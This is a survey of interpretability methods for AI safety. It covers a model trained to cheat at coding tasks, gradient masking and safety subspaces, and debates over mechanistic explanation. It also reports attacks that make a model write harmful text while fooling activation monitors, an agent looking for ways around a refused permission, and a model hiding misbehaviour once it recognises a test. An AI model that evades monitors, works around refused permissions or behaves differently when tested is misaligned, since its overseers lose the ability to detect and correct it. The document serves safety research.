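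J-lens readings can also be ambiguous. MacDiarmid and colleagues fine-tuned a model on documents about cheating at coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers, but almost never did so for a comparison model. These words were already common after fine-tuning on the documents, before the model had practised any cheating, so they might then have reflected the documents' subject rather than a disposition to cheat.

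The researchers found stronger causal evidence by changing the contents of the J-space. They took 10,000 unfinished tasks, interrupted each with a question such as "What would be the most honest thing to do?", and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection on ethical principles. They never trained it on how to finish the tasks. They then tested, without interruptions, whether it would admit having fabricated a bug and whether it would follow hidden instructions to deceive users. In both tests, a lower score means less dishonesty.

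| Test | Original model | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabrication, with ethics-related directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deception | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deception, with ethics-related directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the fabrication test, removing the J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" reduced the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the advantage depended on these directions. On the deception test, removing them made both models worse and reduced the advantage only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that advantage must depend on something else, which the researchers suggest could be other words or changes that the J-lens doesn't capture.

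They recommend using the J-lens as one auditing tool among several. It identifies only concepts that a single token can express. If training reinforced a misaligned behaviour until it became automatic, that behaviour might also bypass the J-space, as the continuation of the Spanish passage did.

### Training knowledge into a removable part

Another approach is to decide before training where some of the model's knowledge will go. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network each training example can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In each layer of a transformer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons for knowledge they wanted to remove. They then treated the training text in three ways:

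- **Text labelled as unwanted:** the whole network processes it, but only the reserved weights change.
- **Text labelled as wanted:** the reserved weights are temporarily zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled text:** training proceeds as usual.

Suppose the gradient of the loss is 0.3 for a reserved weight f and 0.4 for an ordinary weight r. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would change f by −0.03 and r by −0.04. If the text is labeled "unwanted", f still changes by −0.03 but r does not change. After training, the researchers permanently set all the reserved weights to zero.

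Developers can already leave dangerous text out of the training data, but they inevitably miss some of it. Gradient masking copes better with such mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change the reserved part too, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model with 64 million parameters that they trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

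leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token that the filter misses. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It also did better on medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered one. Masking needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

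The researchers tested whether the knowledge was really gone by fine-tuning each model on biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had learned the subject normally. They also tested RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model, for comparison.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore normal performance |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
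| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, masking removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as never teaching it. The masked model's slightly worse general performance may explain some of the delay. When the researchers compared the masked model with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match general performance, the later part of the recovery looked the same.

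The contextual description of the reserved part is that the model is much worse at biology without it. Nobody has given an isolated or constitutive description of what the part's neurons compute. Those descriptions matter less if developers delete the part, because the reviewer then assesses the model that remains. Shilov and colleagues note that they used small models and harmless subjects, and measured only how well the models predict text. They also expect that someone could still supply dangerous information in a prompt and ask the finished model to use it.

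An earlier experiment was less successful. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used gradient masking to direct repeated text into one group of neurons and all other text into another, in order to remove what the model had memorised. The masked model did worse than an ordinary one even before the removal. As training continued, removing the memorisation neurons also hurt its performance on new text more, evidently because the other neurons had come to depend on them. Selective gradient masking counters this by training the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. Memorised passages may also be harder to separate from general ability than knowledge of a subject such as biology.

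### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters for directions that served safety alone, and found none. Ordinary safety training doesn't reserve any part of the network, but if it did concentrate its effects in a few such directions, developers could protect them when they fine-tune a model for another purpose.

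They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and ranked the directions of change by size. The largest directions form a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers and divided each new change in the weights into a part inside the candidate subspace and a part outside it. For example, if a change is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the inside part is (3, 0) and the outside part is (0, 4). The share of the change that lies inside is

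3² / (3² + 4²) = 9/25 = 0.36

If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful change than of the useful one. The two shares were about the same, and no larger than for randomly chosen directions. Keeping only the part of a change inside the subspace did preserve more of its effect than keeping a random part of the same size, but this was true for both better maths and more harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model's behaviour.

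They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful answers, then removed the part of the change inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but maths accuracy also fell, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions. A developer who used this method to filter out harmful training would lose much of the useful training too.

The safety subspace might have been somewhere else, so they compared the main directions of different changes with one another. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the main directions of two changes, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

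overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / (smaller of k₁ and k₂)

The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the other, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, and two random planes in a 1,000-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.002. In some models, the greatest overlap was between harmful training and maths. In models that had received only safety-specific tuning, it was between the safety tuning and maths. Both results are surprising, because one would expect the most overlap between safety training and harmful training, which push the same behaviour in opposite directions.

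The activations gave a similar result. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded them for maths prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts, with 5,000 prompts in each set. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths prompts.

These experiments are good evidence against a defence that protects or filters the largest directions. They are weaker evidence for the broader claim that safety has no separate direction, because a small direction contributes little to a comparison of large ones. In the Anthropic experiments, the J-space part of a concept held little of the concept's variance but had most of the effect on the answer. The toxic persona feature is a single direction out of 2.1 million. Refusal of harmful requests can depend on a few directions in a model's activations.

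The several uses of "fake" suggest that a direction can control a behaviour and also have other functions. Repeating Ponkshe and colleagues' filtering experiment with directions chosen for their effect on harmful answers instead of their size could test this more directly. If removing those directions reduced harmfulness and left accuracy at maths unchanged, developers would have a part they could adjust separately, at least for the kinds of harm and useful work tested.

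## From a located component to a judgement of safety

A safety reviewer has to judge a whole model, and a located component is only one part of it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that knowledge of the parts can still support such a judgement if it includes how they work together. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone can test, so testing alone can't rule out failures on new ones.
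2. A claim that the model is safe therefore has to generalise beyond the tested inputs.
3. Explanations of single outputs don't generalise in this way. They may show which part of a picture mattered to one classification, but not how the model would treat a different picture.
4. An account of the model's functional organisation does generalise, because it describes what the working parts do and how they interact.
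5. Anyone who wants to use a model safely where the stakes are high therefore needs such an account as well as tests.

The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations and to be able to intervene in its operation. Kästner and Crook think overseers need this kind of account to do both.

### The apple labelled "phone"

Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the picture as a phone. Kästner and Crook say nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. A method that highlights the influential part of the picture would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found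 neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to text, so the written word "phone" can have much the same effect as a picture of a phone. If, for example, the fruit adds 3 to the score for "apple" and the word adds 5 to the score for "phone", CLIP classifies the picture as a phone.

Anyone who knows about these neurons can expect the same mistake with other objects and other words. Kästner and Crook imagine a model with a similar weakness scanning for weapons at an airport, where a smuggler could try writing "hairdryer" on a gun.

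Knowing about the neurons gives testers a reason to try a whole class of pictures that they might otherwise have overlooked, although a tester might also have thought of labelling fruit without looking inside the model. Testers can't tell from the neurons how large the writing has to be to mislead CLIP, or whether CLIP has weaknesses unrelated to text.

Kästner and Crook go further and call for holistic explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. Their main case study, however, is the curve circuit in InceptionV1, which involves about 50,000 parameters in five early layers. Whether such a partial account is good enough depends on what the reviewer wants to claim.

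### Presence, removal and absence

| Claim | What the reviewer has to show |
|---|---|
| **Presence:** the model contains a hazardous component | Changing the component changes a harmful behaviour, on inputs like those in real use |
| **Removal:** changing the component removes the hazard | The behaviour does not return on any input that the claim covers |
| **Absence:** the model contains no such component | The decomposition is complete, and whatever it leaves unexplained is too small to produce the behaviour on any input |

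A partial decomposition can establish presence, because one well-tested example is enough.

It is harder to show that a behaviour has been removed. Silencing the neurons that respond to "phone" might stop that label from working, but other labels could still mislead CLIP, and the model might no longer recognise real phones. In a language model, backup components may also take over. A claim of removal therefore includes the claim that nothing else in the model will produce the same behaviour. Reviewers can test this by trying hard to bring the behaviour back, as Shilov and colleagues did when they retrained their models on biology.

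Like a compact proof, a claim of absence needs an upper bound on the effect of whatever the decomposition leaves unexplained. Test prompts can't establish that bound. Suppose the explained parts always score refusing a harmful request at least 3 points higher than complying with it. Across a million test prompts, the unexplained part might change this lead by only 0.1 points on average. But on an unusual phrase that none of the prompts contained, it could reduce a lead of 3 points by 5, and the model would comply.

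The decomposition also has to be complete, because a reviewer can't establish the lead of 3 without examining every part that contributes to it. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A reviewer who examined 99.9 per cent of them would still have 30,000 left, any of which could belong to the mechanism she was looking for.

### Complexity and rare cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone will come to understand large models through their neurons and circuits. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can keep in mind might have to fit into a kilobyte. If such a short description were accurate, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short description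 will therefore leave out unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, and these are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. In 2021, for example, researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model used for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits.

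Kästner and Crook answer the complexity objection by saying that nobody has to explain a model parameter by parameter, because patterns recur and one description can cover many neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. The researchers who studied the curve circuit could summarise its 50,000 parameters in a few sentences. Part of the dispute is about what to call the research. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, because a component can be a pattern spread over many neurons. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism, because a mechanistic approach needn't treat lower levels as more important than higher ones.

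The point about rare cases is more serious, but it does not affect all three claims equally. CLIP's mistake with the apple was an unusual case, and looking at neurons helped to explain it without any need to compress the whole model. A claim that something is absent, however, has to cover every unusual case, so a summary that leaves some out can't support it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability research had been "roughly nonexistent". Three months later, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the number of success stories was rising fast. Developers have since used internal features in safety audits of their own models, which makes Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict hard to defend.

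### Whether high reliability is possible

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, rejects his earlier view that looking inside models was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning behind that view was that a deceptive model could tell testers whatever they wanted to hear, but its internal processing would presumably be harder to fake. Nanda still thinks that tests of outputs are unreliable, but he now thinks that interpretability has equally deep problems, including superposition, errors in its tools and the difficulty of proving a negative. Researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed it, and it is unclear how much of a model they would have to understand to rule it out.

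A commenter on the post proposed a way round this. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, including any deception hidden in it. They would then not need to make a claim about the original model. One reply was that the part they kept might contain more than they realised, because the exact strengths of its features could carry unnoticed information. Many rules of thumb that each make sense might also have unexpected effects in combination. Another commenter knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Discarding the rest would also currently reduce performance, since even Bushnaq and colleagues' small model predicted text noticeably worse when they kept only the subcomponents that seemed necessary.

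Nanda still wants interpretability among the safeguards, because it may catch cases that other tests miss. Suppose a test of outputs misses 10 per cent of deceptive models and an internal test misses 20 per cent. If the misses are independent, both tests fail on only 2 per cent:

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

If the internal test misses every model that the output test misses, using both still leaves 10 per cent undetected. The value of the internal test therefore depends on which models it misses, as well as how many.

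Kästner and Crook could accept most of this, since they say that mechanistic interpretability is not a panacea. Another commenter suggested that internal evidence may deserve more weight than Nanda gives it, because companies work hard to train models to sound friendly, so a model's outputs may be a less faithful guide than its activations.

Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why the DeepMind team has moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The errors of learned dictionaries do not seem to be going away, self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret, and models increasingly use tools to carry out long tasks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on related tasks with a clear result, such as extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Sparse autoencoders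 did worse on some of these tasks than the team had expected. For instance, probes built on sparse features mostly did not generalise better to new kinds of input.

This policy suits claims of presence and removal, for which partial understanding can be useful. But Nanda and colleagues also want to judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on such tasks rather than by its approximation error, and a claim of absence depends on that error. They don't say that all researchers should give up the more ambitious goal, but if everyone did, nobody would be working towards the evidence that a claim of absence needs.

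### One behaviour with many internal patterns

Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can produce it, as different nervous systems might each produce pain. Some critics of mechanistic interpretability think the same is true of harmful behaviour in a network. If so, a reviewer who finds one pattern behind a harmful behaviour can't assume the behaviour will always come with that pattern.

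Bailey and colleagues provided evidence for this in 2024. They tested monitors, including probes and monitors based on sparse autoencoders, that read a model's activations and flag harmful output. They searched for additions to the prompt that would make the model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. These attacks still produced harmful text more than 90 per cent of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of it. They also repeatedly retrained a monitor on all the attacks found so far and searched for a new attack that would defeat it, succeeding more than 70 times. Self-repair suggests that networks are similarly flexible in how they reach an answer.

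A defender of mechanisms can reply that an attack may fool a monitor without making the network use a different mechanism. A probe learns what usually accompanies harmful text, and an attack might change those signals without changing what the later layers use to produce the text. The attackers also optimised against the monitor they wanted to defeat, and some of them altered the vectors that represent the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do.

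The defender's best option is probably to identify the component by its role, meaning what later layers do with its output, so that several patterns can count as the same component. But to rely on a monitor of that component, a reviewer would have to show that no route to the harmful text bypasses it, which is another claim of absence.

### What counts as deception

Researchers can assign a part a role in deception only if they have said what deception is, or in Craver's terms, specified ψ. Williams and colleagues report that philosophers usually define deceiving as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. Lying usually means making a false statement that one doesn't believe. A footballer's feint deceives without being a lie, and a novelist can write falsehoods without lying or deceiving.

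The definitions refer to intentions or beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have either. One could drop this requirement and say that a model deceives if its answers predictably mislead its users. A tester could then detect deception by studying the answers and the users, without looking inside the model at all. The following invented cases show how the possible definitions come apart:

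| Case | Is the statement false? | Does it predictably mislead? | Is misleading someone its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's lie in a story that the user requested | Yes | No | No |
| A wrong date that the model states confidently | Yes | Yes | No |
| A true remark that stops a tester from opening a file | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a component is active when the model represents its own statement as false. It would probably be active for the villain's lie and inactive in the other two cases. A reviewer who used it to detect deception would flag the story and miss the remark to the tester.

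Researchers who want a richer definition can look for states that function like beliefs. Early studies trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one team called this extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that some of the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later built better datasets and intervened on the activations to test whether they affected the output. Herrmann and Levinstein have since suggested that states can be belief-like by degrees, so a component's role in lying may also be a matter of degree.

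Even a good definition wouldn't tell developers which components to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three conceal information that the model has. Developers should presumably remove the first and keep the other two, but to justify this choice, they have to consider who has a right to the information and who would be harmed by not having it, which no measurement of the circuits can determine.

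### The same component in an agent

A component can also be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Suppose a component makes a model try a different approach after a failure. In a chat window, it might lead the model to attempt a second proof when the first one fails. In an agent with a command line, it might lead the model to look for a way around a permission that the user has refused. The component's description in isolation is the same in both systems, but the component contributes to an unauthorised action only in the agent.

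OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable change in the behaviour of a whole model. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured, and paused access. It notes that persistence helps such a model with difficult problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Suppose the chance of an unwanted action is 1 in 1,000 at each step and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one in n steps is

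1 − 0.999ⁿ

If the steps are independent, a risk of 0.1 per cent per step adds up to about 63 per cent over 1,000 steps. The risk could be higher if the model keeps looking for ways around an obstacle, because the steps are then not independent.

OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match the kinds and lengths of task a model will carry out in real use, and it built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. Researchers should apply the same standard to the prompts they use to test a component, because a finding from single questions may not hold after the model has spent hours reading its own notes and the results of its commands. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic knowledge can't predict every effect of using a model in a particular social setting, but they expect it to generalise better than explanations of single outputs.

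### What safety cases rest on at present

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

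OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company combines several layers of protection. During training, when a model's alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. When more people can use a model, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. OpenAI also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

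Developers can use a sandbox, or a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, without first locating a component for deception. Both resemble the external guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The company's leaders propose that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold, and that the criteria for the first threshold focus on how well people can monitor models. Kästner and Crook suggest instead requiring some mechanistic explanation of a system before a developer uses it where mistakes could be serious and hard to reverse. They add that the delay would give political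 institutions time to respond.

Anthropic has used internal evidence mainly to check other evidence. Nanda and colleagues describe Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Their understanding of the model's internals was also very incomplete. Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from suppressing evaluation awareness or is a side effect of the intervention, so the 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use.

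A simplified safety case based on these practices would have four premises:

1. The model rarely misbehaved in tests.
2. It behaves in use much as it did in the tests.
3. If it misbehaves, people or automated monitors will usually notice.
4. If they don't, sandboxes and limits on access will keep the harm small.

The audit of Sonnet 4.5 bears on the second premise, because it tested whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of sparse features during the training of Claude Mythos Preview bears on the third. Behavioural tests, written reasoning and ordinary security engineering can support most of the other premises, and none requires the model to lack a component for deception. Evidence about internal components is therefore a small part of such an argument, though nobody can measure exactly how small. Without that evidence, however, reviewers of Sonnet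 4.5 would have had a misalignment rate of zero and less reason to doubt it.
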